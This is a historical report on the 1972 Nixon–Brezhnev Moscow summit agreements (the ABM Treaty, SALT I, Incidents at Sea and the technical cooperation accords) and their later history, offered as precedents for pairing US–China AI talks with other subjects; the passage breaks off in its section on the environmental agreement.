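# The 1972 Moscow summit agreements and smallpox eradication as precedents for pairing AI talks with other risks

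## What was signed in Moscow in May 1972

Richard Nixon, President of the United States, and Leonid Brezhnev, General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, met in Moscow from 22 to 30 May 1972. At the summit, their governments signed two nuclear arms agreements, the ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement. In the same week they signed or announced agreements on the environment, health, space, science and technology, safety at sea and trade. The summit was a high point of détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension that lasted from about 1969 to 1979. In those years both countries also contributed to the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, which was not part of any summit package.

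In this report, pairing means negotiating or announcing agreements on different subjects together, whether or not one agreement is conditional on another. The Moscow package raises the question of whether technical cooperation helped arms control last, arms control made technical cooperation possible, or both followed the general state of relations. Smallpox offers a comparison because the United States and the Soviet Union worked on it without any package. The question matters again because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI), and their negotiators can keep those talks separate or pair them with other subjects.

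### What each side wanted

When Nixon took office in January 1969, American troops were fighting in Vietnam and the Soviet nuclear arsenal was catching up with the American one. By the 1972 summit, the Soviet Union had more land-based missile launchers, while the United States was ahead in several other kinds of strategic capability. The State Department's once-secret history, *U.S. Soviet Summits, 1972-1979* (1985), traces how the two leaders came to meet. Its historians had no access to presidential papers, so they relied heavily on the memoirs of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to explain motives.

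By that account, Nixon wanted Soviet help over Vietnam and the prestige of a summit. His invasion of Cambodia in 1970 set off protests at home, and Kissinger recalled that Nixon thought a dramatic peace move could paralyse the protesters. The 1972 election increased his interest in a summit.

Witnesses cited China as the main Soviet motive for the summit. Kissinger flew secretly to Peking in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. Kissinger, his aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the summit and later defected, all believed that this opening hastened the Moscow meeting. The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) quotes Brezhnev telling Kissinger that a cancelled summit would be "quite a big gift to the Chinese". Shevchenko also said that Soviet military leaders had come to see that arms treaties could hold down spending and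 give them time to narrow the technological gap. Sonnenfeldt replied that Soviet arms spending never levelled off.

Trade and technology also mattered to Moscow, which wanted credits, American grain and American investment in Siberian natural gas. In a letter of January 1972, Brezhnev asked for "positive decisions" on trade and proposed that officials negotiate several minor agreements in advance for signature at the summit. So the idea of a package was at least partly Soviet. In *The Way to the Rubicon*, Yungblud (2022) sees the agreements of 1972–1974 as an advantage for the United States because they steered the competition towards living standards, openness and consumer goods, where the Americans were stronger.

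### Linkage

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. Nixon explained it to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at their first meeting on 17 February 1969, saying that a summit would have to wait for progress on the Middle East, Vietnam and arms talks. In January 1971 Kissinger proposed making talks on Western access to Berlin depend on progress in SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and making SALT depend on the Soviet Union's willingness to freeze its offensive build-up. He put economic agreements last in this sequence because he regarded most trade with the Soviet Union as a favour to it.

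The Soviets did the same to the Americans. Through the spring and summer of 1970, Dobrynin kept raising issues on which Moscow wanted progress before it would agree to a summit. Kissinger later complained that "they were playing our game of 1969".

Vietnam showed how far either government would carry the principle. On 8 May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon announced that he was resuming the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong and mining Haiphong harbour. Kissinger had expected such a step to make the Soviets cancel the summit. They did not, and according to Shevchenko they never seriously considered it. On the evening of 24 May, Brezhnev and two colleagues berated Nixon about the war at Brezhnev's country house. Kissinger thought they were performing for a transcript they could send to Hanoi. In the summit's final communiqué, each side just restated its old position on Indochina.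 Washington had wanted to link Vietnam to everything else, but the summit went ahead because Moscow was willing to keep it separate from the war.

The White House could not keep control of linkage either. In August 1972 the Soviet government put an exit tax on Jewish emigrants. Senator Henry Jackson then led Congress in tying a new trade agreement, signed that October, to freer emigration. The agreement promised the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation status, the ordinary tariff treatment that most trading partners receive, but that promise had still not taken effect by 1985. Pulcini's *The 1972 Moscow Summit* describes a larger problem. Because the US government treated détente as indivisible, arms control depended on relations as a whole and lost momentum when they soured.

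### The package

Nixon arrived on the afternoon of 22 May. At the first full session the next morning, he and Brezhnev arranged to sign an agreement each day to get the most publicity. The table lists the results.

| Date (1972) | Agreement | Signatories (US; Soviet) | Subject | Implementing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May | Environmental protection | Nixon; Nikolai Podgorny, head of state | Joint research and joint measures on the environment | Joint committee on environmental protection |
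| 23 May | Medical science and public health | William Rogers, Secretary of State; Boris Petrovsky, health minister | Joint research, starting with cancer, heart disease and environmental health | Joint committee for health cooperation |
| 24 May | Science and technology | Rogers; Vladimir Kirillin, chairman of the state committee for science and technology | Joint programmes in non-sensitive fields | Joint commission on scientific and technical cooperation |
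| 24 May | Space | Nixon; Alexei Kosygin, head of government | Compatible docking systems and a joint flight planned for 1975 | NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences |
| 25 May | Incidents at Sea | John Warner, Secretary of the Navy; Admiral Sergei Gorshkov | Rules for warships and military aircraft operating close together | The two navies, with a yearly review meeting |
| 26 May | ABM Treaty | Nixon; Brezhnev | Limits on defences against ballistic missiles | Standing Consultative Commission |
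| 26 May | SALT I Interim Agreement | Nixon; Brezhnev | Five-year freeze on ballistic missile launchers | Standing Consultative Commission |
| 29 May | Joint Commercial Commission | None separately; recorded in the communiqué | Negotiating a trade agreement and monitoring trade | The commission itself |
| 29 May | Basic Principles of Relations | Nixon; Brezhnev | Twelve rules of conduct | None of its own |

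American officials had prepared another agreement, on access to ports and the sharing of cargoes, for announcement in Moscow. In the closing communiqué of 29 May, however, the two governments could agree only to continue negotiating on maritime matters (American Presidency Project, *Joint Communique Following Discussions With Soviet Leaders*, 1972). They signed the maritime agreement in Washington on 14 October 1972.

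The arms agreements were still unfinished while ministers held their daily ceremonies. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, bargained over missile silos and submarines into the early hours of 26 May and provisionally postponed the signing until Sunday. Later that morning the Soviets accepted the American position and insisted on signing the same evening. The State Department historians thought the summit would have failed without an agreement on SALT, but nobody appears to have thought the same about the agreements on cancer research or pollution.

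The Soviet leaders prized the Basic Principles because they read the document as American recognition that the Soviet Union was a fully equal superpower. Its text, in the American Presidency Project's *Basic Principles of Relations*, commits the two countries to "peaceful coexistence" and restraint, and rules out seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other". The tenth principle, on technical cooperation, says the two governments would set up joint commissions in every feasible field to give their ties permanence. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* describes the declaration as a Soviet draft that Washington accepted almost unchanged and that obscured the real conflicts between the two countries. Still, Kissinger and Middle East specialists believed that its language, along with that of the communiqué, weighed heavily in Egypt's decision to expel its Soviet advisers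 that summer, and President Anwar Sadat's memoirs support this view.

### How officials prepared the technical agreements

Scientific exchanges between the two countries had run under a general exchanges agreement since 1958, mostly as visits by individual scientists. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *A Progress Report on United States-Soviet Union Cooperative Programs* that American agencies began looking in 1970 and 1971 for a way to move from getting acquainted to solving problems jointly. Some had reached agreements with their Soviet counterparts before the summit gave this work a new status. The clearest example is health, where an exchange of letters on 11 February 1972 created the joint committee that the May agreement then took over.

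Officials hurried other agreements to meet the summit date. In April 1972 Sonnenfeldt warned Kissinger, in *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff*, that he had to make urgent decisions if the science and environment agreements were to be ready in time. Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, was about to leave on a two-week tour of East Asia, and Dobrynin had suggested that he stop in Moscow on the way home to settle the text of the science agreement, which the State Department's lawyers had not yet seen. Gordon MacDonald of the Council on Environmental Quality was ready to lead a team to Moscow for the environment agreement and had telephoned Sonnenfeldt at least three times for a decision. Kissinger approved both trips. Sonnenfeldt had reassured him that "we can always drag our feet later, if necessary", so the White House did see some use in being able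 to slow these agreements down.

Just before the summit, Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, listing seven bilateral agreements that should be ready for announcement: space, environment, health, science and technology, maritime matters, incidents at sea and the commercial commission. He gave each a paragraph and advised Nixon that, except for commercial matters, he would probably not want to spend much time on any of them with the Soviet leaders. The memorandum does not make any of them conditional on SALT, so the agreements were paired with the arms talks with little linkage between them. Even the incidents at sea agreement, the closest of the seven to a security matter, was mainly the work of naval officers. In early May they were still arguing over whether to set exact distances between ships and aircraft,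 as the Soviets wanted, or to use general wording about prudence.

In his memoirs Kissinger wrote that the technical accords "were not politically significant", though they would show that two industrial powers had interests in common. He remembered the biggest problem as the rivalry between the White House and the departments over credit. They settled it by saving most of the agreements for the summit, where the Cabinet members whose staffs had negotiated them would sign in front of Nixon and Brezhnev.

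Kissinger had his own reasons to rate these agreements low. He ran the important negotiations himself through a private channel with Dobrynin and left the technical ones to the departments. But his advice to Nixon in May 1972 was consistent with his memoirs, so hindsight does not explain his judgement. He was judging what the agreements were worth when they were signed, and he could not have known then whether they would matter after some years of joint work.

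### From four agreements to eleven

Four of the agreements signed in Moscow were technical agreements, as this report uses the term. They covered the environment, health, space, and science and technology. The two countries signed four more during Brezhnev's visit to the United States in June 1973, on agriculture, transportation, studies of the oceans, and the peaceful uses of atomic energy. They signed another three when Nixon returned to Moscow in the summer of 1974, on energy, housing and construction, and artificial heart research, bringing the total to eleven.

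The signings were still partly for show. In 1973 the Soviets proposed signing everything on one day. The State Department objected that the agreements would then look "prepared and canned in advance", so officials spread the ceremonies over five days. After Nixon resigned in August 1974, Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter held three more summits with Brezhnev. Arms control still led the agenda, but the leaders signed no bilateral agreements of this kind at any of them.

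The agreements took longer to carry out than to sign. In July 1972 the two sides picked six fields for the science and technology agreement, including energy, water resources and the use of computers in management. But Kirillin had to ask for a second postponement of the joint commission's first meeting, according to a briefing paper published by the Office of the Historian. The programme eventually grew to eleven working groups, by Carey's count in *Science, Technology and Superpowers*.

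### Three claims about pairing

Nixon made the case for the technical agreements to Congress on 1 June 1972, two days after leaving the Soviet Union. In the passage the GAO reprinted, he spoke of "habits of cooperation", of stronger institutional ties, and of a "steadily growing vested interest in the maintenance of good relations". These are separate arguments, and testing them requires different evidence.

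One argument is that contacts build trust. Officials and scientists who meet every year learn how the other side works, which should ease suspicion in harder negotiations as well. To support this, we would need some sign that the contacts gave arms negotiators a person, channel or piece of information they would otherwise have lacked, since friendly relations among oceanographers would not be enough.

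Another argument is that benefits give each side something to lose. Nixon made it in his memoirs, in a passage that the Nixon Foundation quotes. He thought Soviet leaders would have to enter commercial, technical and scientific ties in a "balance sheet of gains and losses" before any foreign adventure, though he did not think these ties could prevent wars by themselves. If he was right, a government should at some point have held back from something it wanted for fear of losing the cooperation. Such restraint leaves few traces, so the claim is hard to confirm. It is easier to refute, with a case in which the benefits were available and the government went ahead anyway. Threatening to withdraw the benefits is also awkward, because the side that carries out the threat loses its own share and has less to withhold the next time.

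The last is that agencies and scientists become a constituency for the agreements. Joint committees have staff, budgets and unfinished projects, so the people who run them have reason to defend the agreements when the two governments fall out. Evidence for this is easier to find, since one can look at which agreements the governments renewed, which they let lapse in 1982, and who argued for them. But a constituency for heart research does not necessarily support arms control. Its members might save their own programme without influencing missile policy, or save it by persuading both governments that it had nothing to do with missiles.

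## The arms control agreements signed in Moscow

The ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement were two halves of a bargain. The Soviet government wanted to stop the United States from building a large missile defence, and the Nixon administration wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. Negotiators handled the two subjects together because many of them had come to believe that missile defences led governments to build more missiles.

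### The case against missile defence

Suppose country A deters an attack by keeping enough missiles to strike back. If country B puts interceptors around its cities, some of A's missiles will no longer get through. A then builds more missiles, or fits several warheads to each, so that enough still arrive. B now faces a bigger force and orders more interceptors. On 15 June 1972 Kissinger told members of Congress that the ABM Treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". Burr (2001) quotes the briefing in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, his introduction to the declassified records of the talks.

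Kissinger had at first held nearly the opposite view. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest, because a ban would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought the size of that retaliation would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis. The administration was then planning Safeguard, a system of twelve sites meant to stop accidental launches and a small future Chinese missile force. Some of the sites would also protect Minuteman, the main American land-based missile.

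Congress made that plan hard to carry out. Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a tie in the Senate in August 1969 to save Safeguard, and Congress never fully funded it after that. Nixon and Kissinger came to see it as something to trade for Soviet concessions on missiles. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each country to defending its capital. Burr suggests that the White House may have expected a refusal, which would have helped it ask Congress for more sites. But the Soviet delegation was interested, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that news of their interest would leak and weaken the case for Safeguard.

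The Soviet side also had doubts about missile defence. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that Moscow had scaled back the system around the capital, probably because Soviet planners recognised that a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust it. So the treaty restricted a technology that Congress did not want to pay for and that Soviet planners may no longer have trusted.

Offensive weapons were harder to agree on. The Soviets wanted to count American aircraft and missiles in Europe that could reach their territory, and Washington refused because of its commitments to its NATO allies. The talks stalled from autumn 1970 until spring 1971. In May 1971, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *ABM Treaty*, secret exchanges between Kissinger and Dobrynin produced an outline for a treaty on defences and a more limited agreement on offensive missiles.

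### Two defended areas, then one

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprints the ABM Treaty with the US government's commentary in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The centres had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that the areas could not merge into a regional shield. These limits gave each country at most 200 interceptors, which could do little against an attack by more than a thousand missiles.

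Other articles closed loopholes in these limits. They banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, as well as upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down ballistic ones. Article VI also restricted new early-warning radars to the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. Radars placed there could give warning without adding much to a defence of the interior, whereas a large radar deep inland could help guide interceptors to incoming warheads. This rule later caused the treaty's most serious dispute.

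Neither government used its full allowance. Kissinger admitted in private that he had "no military rationale" for the silo sites in the American proposals. The Soviet government did not want a silo site either, and Congress would not pay to defend Washington. At the Moscow summit of 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut each country's allowance from two areas to one. The Soviets kept their defence of Moscow, and the Americans chose the missile fields near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Each country could switch its choice once. The American site has been inactive since 1976, according to FAS's *Protocol to the Treaty*.

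### The launcher freeze

The Interim Agreement limited launchers, in practice silos on land and missile tubes on submarines. Neither country could start building new fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, or convert launchers for light missiles to hold modern heavy ones. A country could add submarine launchers only if it scrapped an equal number of older launchers. The figures below come from the text and commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), except for the totals and differences, which are calculated from those figures.

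| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 (American estimate) |
| Submarine launchers at the starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Highest number of submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Older launchers to scrap in order to reach it | 54 | 210 |
| Highest number of modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

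The agreement gave no figure for land-based launchers. The two governments agreed to freeze their numbers at existing levels, and the Soviet total was an estimate from American intelligence.

American officials accepted the lower totals partly because they had no plans to build more launchers during the five years. According to FAS's *SALT 1*, the number of American strategic missiles had not changed since 1967, while Soviet land-based missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks. In *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), from the month of the summit, the government justified the submarine limits by pointing out that the Soviets were building eight or nine submarines a year. It estimated that they could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles in five years, while the freeze limited them to 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The government wrote the notes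 to defend the agreement, but conceded in them that the Soviets might not have planned to build more land-based missiles than they already had. Senator Jackson was not satisfied and persuaded Congress to ask for equal levels in any later treaty.

The agreement did not cover bombers, where the United States was ahead, or mobile land-based missiles. It also did not define a "heavy" missile. The American delegation tried to fill some of these gaps with its own statements. For example, it warned that it would treat any missile significantly bigger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviets did not agree, so the statement did not bind them.

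On 9 May 1972, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, linked limits on missile defenses to limits on offensive arms. He said the United States could have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides failed to reach a fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years.

### How warheads multiplied

The freeze also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. By 1972 the United States was installing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which allow one missile to send several warheads to separate targets. American agencies had considered a ban on them in 1969, but Kissinger objected that it would leave the United States with fewer warheads to retaliate with after a Soviet attack.

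This omission allowed the United States to more than double the warheads on its Minuteman missiles without adding launchers. Of the 1,054 American silos, about 1,000 held Minuteman missiles and 54 held older Titans. With one warhead on each Minuteman, the 1,000 silos carried 1,000 warheads. The United States went on to put the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, in 550 of them, leaving 450 with one warhead each, for a total of 550 × 3 + 450 = 2,100.

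The Soviet Union could gain more because its missiles were bigger. Edward Rowny, the Army general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the Soviet SS-18 carried ten warheads and the SS-19 six. SS-18s in about 300 heavy-missile silos could therefore carry about 3,000 warheads.

Multiple warheads also reduced the number of missiles needed for a surprise attack. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo, destroying 1,000 Minuteman silos takes 2,000 warheads. The Soviet Union would have needed 2,000 land-based missiles with one warhead each, more than the freeze allowed it, but only 200 with ten each, which would have left most of its force in reserve. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, similarly describes a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles as a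 threat to the whole Minuteman force. It concludes that the lack of limits on MIRVs and modernisation made the arms race worse.

American officials disagreed about the threat. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs considered a successful first strike on Minuteman extremely unlikely, and the Air Force thought the danger was greatly exaggerated. American submarines would also have survived to retaliate. Rowny was a determined critic of SALT II, and Nixon had let Jackson choose him for the delegation, so his account comes from one side of the argument. But a Nixon administration veteran who defended the first agreement also accepted, in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, that multiple warheads were making the SALT method obsolete.

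Missiles with several warheads stayed in production after the ABM Treaty had removed most of their original justification. A main reason for putting several warheads on a missile was to overwhelm defences, and the treaty ruled out large ones.

### Checking from space

Both agreements relied on national technical means of verification, chiefly satellites, so neither country had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its weapons from them, but neither had to change its existing construction practices.

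The method of checking compliance influenced what the agreements limited. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, told senators in the Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that American planners had shifted their focus from missiles to launchers around 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor. Satellite photographs can be used to count silos, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. This made a warhead limit harder to negotiate, though Kissinger's objections show that Washington also wanted the weapons.

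The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with questions that satellite monitoring could not settle. The United States and the Soviet Union created it under the ABM Treaty in December 1972, and their delegations met in private in Geneva. They wrote the procedures for scrapping old launchers, notified each other of completed work and answered each other's complaints. By September 1979 they had completed fifteen sessions and started another.

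In 1973 American intelligence found new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. They would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. The Soviet commissioner said they were launch-control centres, and the United States accepted this in 1977 after further discussion and more intelligence. American analysts also suspected that a Soviet anti-aircraft radar had tracked ballistic missiles in tests, perhaps as a first step towards a banned missile defence. The Soviets denied it, but the suspicious activity stopped shortly after the Americans raised the matter.

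The Commission also handled a clear breach. Under the submarine rules, the Soviets had to dismantle 51 older launchers by early 1976, but they finished dismantling only ten in time. They admitted the delay before the Americans could complain. They then agreed to finish by 1 June and to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had done so, and they kept both promises.

The Soviets had complaints too. The US Air Force covered Minuteman silos with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet during construction. The Air Force said the shelters kept out the weather, but the Soviets objected that they blocked the view from space. In 1977 the United States reduced the shelters' size by almost half. The Soviets were still dissatisfied, and during the SALT II talks the Americans said they were prepared to give up the shelters altogether.

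The Commission could not resolve one American complaint, which concerned the Soviet SS-19. The SS-19 was much larger than the light missile it replaced, but it broke no rule because the two sides had never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile. The negotiators had to settle the definition in SALT II.

Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, had reason to describe the Commission's record favourably, because they had run its American side and were testifying while the Carter administration was seeking approval for SALT II. Still, their account includes a Soviet breach, an unresolved definition and a valid Soviet concern about American conduct. Both men credited privacy with much of the Commission's success, because it let the delegations discuss an ambiguous photograph without outsiders immediately treating it as proof of cheating.

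### What happened to SALT

The Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977, according to the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*. Negotiations on its replacement began in November 1972 but were still unfinished by that date. In September 1977 the two governments said in separate statements that they would continue to respect its limits while they negotiated. In August 1979, almost two years after the agreement expired, their delegations in Geneva were still exchanging the notices it required.

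SALT II took almost seven years to negotiate. American officials insisted on equal totals for missiles and bombers combined, and in the autumn of 1972 they considered levels of about 1,500, 2,200 and 2,500. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981, according to EBSCO's *SALT I and SALT II treaties*. No more than 820 land-based missiles could carry multiple warheads, which was a high limit, but the first direct one on such missiles.

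The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II, and the Senate never voted on it. Holmes (1985) recalled in *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* that Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" during his 1980 campaign. Yet the Reagan administration kept observing the treaty's limits on condition that Moscow did the same. In 1985 it decided to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a limit.

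Holmes wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, shortly before 31 December 1985, when the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it. Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer consider itself bound by SALT II, and at the end of November the country exceeded one of the treaty's limits by converting another bomber to carry cruise missiles. By then, most of the treaty's numerical limits had guided policy for seven years without legal force.

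The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan prevented the ratification of SALT II but did not end compliance with it. The limits were lenient enough to be easy to follow, and each government could still plan its forces knowing roughly how large the other's would be. Leaving would also have freed the other side from the limits, which may be why Reagan's officials took more than five years to abandon a treaty he had condemned.

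### The ABM Treaty under strain

The ABM Treaty had no end date. Either party could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. At the first five-year review in 1977, the two governments agreed that it had worked and needed no changes.

The ABM Treaty was much harder to uphold in the 1980s. In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for missile defences that included weapons in space. According to Burr, government lawyers then tried to reinterpret the treaty so that the Pentagon could develop and deploy such systems. Americans who had negotiated the treaty objected, and the Clinton administration later restored the narrower reading.

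The Standing Consultative Commission also remained in place but became less useful, as the United States stopped wanting it to settle disputes. In *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the Commission, Everard finds that the first Reagan administration heavily downplayed its role and that public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful dialogue harder. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a December 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, claims that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had ordered the American commissioner to accuse the Soviets and forbidden him to explore questionable cases with them. This is a strong claim from an opponent of the administration, but it is consistent with Everard's conclusion.

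The most serious dispute concerned a large radar that American satellites spotted in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, so if its purpose was early warning, it broke Article VI. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the two sides had exempted from some of the radar limits. The Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and the Commission did not settle the matter.

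The Soviet government let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site in 1987. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and his government promised to dismantle it. The ABM Treaty had thus survived both a Soviet breach and an American attempt to interpret away its main restriction. The Soviets changed course under Mikhail Gorbachev, when relations were improving. The Commission might have resolved the case sooner if its members had been willing, but there is no way to be sure.

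The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when relations between the United States and Russia were fairly good. President George W. Bush wanted a national defence against missiles from countries such as North Korea, and his officials openly acknowledged that the treaty did not allow their plans. He gave notice in December 2001. The United States withdrew on 13 June 2002, and builders broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska a few days later, as the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. Less than three weeks before the withdrawal, Bush and President Vladimir Putin had signed a treaty in Moscow to reduce their offensive weapons. Good relations made the withdrawal easier to manage, but they did not prevent it once the United States had decided to build a defence that the treaty banned.

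### The limits left in 2026

Later treaties also limited offensive weapons. START I, signed in 1991, required reductions and expired in December 2009. New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, which SALT I had not limited. In 2021 the two governments used the only extension it permitted, to 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year after expiry if Washington did the same. No ratified treaty has replaced New START, and in late 2026, for the first time since 1972, no treaty in force caps the two countries' strategic missiles, warheads or missile defences. Any restraint now depends on each government's own policy, as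 it did in the last years of SALT II. Some agreements on warning each other about missile launches and accidents survive, but they do not limit the number of weapons.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The other security agreement of May 1972 was meant to prevent incidents at sea and did not limit weapons. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships had shadowed each other, crossed each other's bows and sometimes collided. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, scraped against Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A captain's misjudgement in such an encounter could have started a fight that neither government wanted.

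The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for commanders. Ships had to keep well clear of each other, and those watching a foreign formation could not obstruct its manoeuvres. Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Pilots had to approach ships with caution and could not stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics overhead. The navies also agreed to use set signals to announce their intentions, and to give advance warning of dangerous activities on the high seas.

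The Soviet navy had wanted the agreement to set fixed distances in metres rather than call for prudence. Under such a rule, crews would have to agree on a measurement in the middle of a tense encounter, and a reckless captain could keep to the distance and still be dangerous. General wording leaves more to judgement, so each navy can defend its own captain. The two sides signed without fixed distances and asked a joint committee to study them further, but the study never produced an agreement. In May 1973 the navies instead added a protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas, protocol to agreement* (1973) lists the protocol as taking effect on the day of signature.

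Naval officers met every year to review incidents since their last meeting. Between meetings, they passed complaints through the naval attachés at their embassies. Professionals who understood ship handling could usually deal with a case themselves, without a foreign minister having to protest in public. Duffy and Loukiantzev, writing about compliance disputes between 1981 and 1987, say that these consultations and the Standing Consultative Commission had been productive.

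The reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and American officers complained that Soviet ships were harassing the vessels searching for the wreckage. The two navies still held their review in 1984. In 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. Weinberger then cut the social events from the review due in Washington, and the Soviets put off their visit. The navies met later that year, after a delay of some months.

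The agreement's rules also applied only to the high seas. In February 1988, off the Crimean coast in the Black Sea, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The agreement could not settle that legal dispute, which the two governments resolved the next year in a separate statement on how they interpreted the law of passage.

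The Incidents at Sea Agreement still exists between the United States and Russia. It renews automatically every three years unless one side gives six months' notice, and neither has announced giving notice, so its latest term began in May 2026. American officials cited it in April 2016, after Russian aircraft flew very close to the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. It is less clear how regularly the navies have held their reviews since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The agreement could keep renewing even if the meetings that made it useful became rare.

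### Why the agreements lasted

Each agreement survived for as long as both governments preferred its restrictions to the likely alternative. The ABM Treaty spared them a costly defensive race, until one of them decided it wanted a national defence. The SALT limits let each plan against a known ceiling. The naval agreement suited captains on both sides, who did not want their ships rammed. The agreements were also easy to continue. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, the naval agreement renewed itself, and statements of policy were enough to extend SALT. A government that lost interest had to leave deliberately and publicly.

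The technical agreements do not appear as another reason in the arms negotiators' records. When the Verification Panel, the committee that prepared the American position, planned for SALT II in autumn 1972, it discussed missile numbers, payload, multiple warheads and American weapons in Europe. Smith made the future of the ABM Treaty depend on a further arms agreement and mentioned no other kind of cooperation. The preamble to the 1974 protocol refers to the Basic Principles of 1972, as does the preamble to SALT II in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. One of the twelve principles concerned technical cooperation, but neither preamble mentions it specifically.

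Treaty preambles and planning papers would be unlikely to credit joint cancer research, so its absence from them is weak evidence. The 1979 hearing provides slightly stronger evidence. Graybeal and Buchheim were explaining to senators why the Standing Consultative Commission worked, and it was in their interest to mention anything that had helped. They cited its privacy, its written messages between sessions and improvements in American intelligence. Neither said that scientists or joint committees had supplied a useful contact or calmed a dispute.

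In the preamble to the Interim Agreement, the two governments said that limiting arms would itself help to relax international tension and strengthen trust between states.

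## The environmental agreement

The environmental agreement of 23 May 1972 covered eleven subjects, from air pollution to earthquake prediction, and scientists from the two countries worked under it for the next 22 years.

### Why both governments wanted it

Nixon cared little about the environment, but he followed the polls. In December 1968 a task force under Russell Train, a tax judge who had become a conservationist, warned him that pollution was now a pressing political issue. In 1970 Nixon made Train chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body. As the summit approached, Train wrote to Kissinger and the State Department that an environmental agreement announced alongside the SALT talks could attract wide press coverage. Gnisci (2024) argues in *Russell E. Train* that the agreement also offered Nixon a political benefit before the November election. Gnisci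 describes the environment as a subject Nixon could discuss with the East without alienating conservatives at home.

Soviet leaders wanted recognition as equals, and a treaty with the United States gave them that while requiring little of them. They were less interested in the environment as a global problem. Two weeks after the signing, the United Nations opened its first conference on the human environment in Stockholm, and the Soviet Union boycotted it because East Germany had not been invited on the same terms as West Germany.

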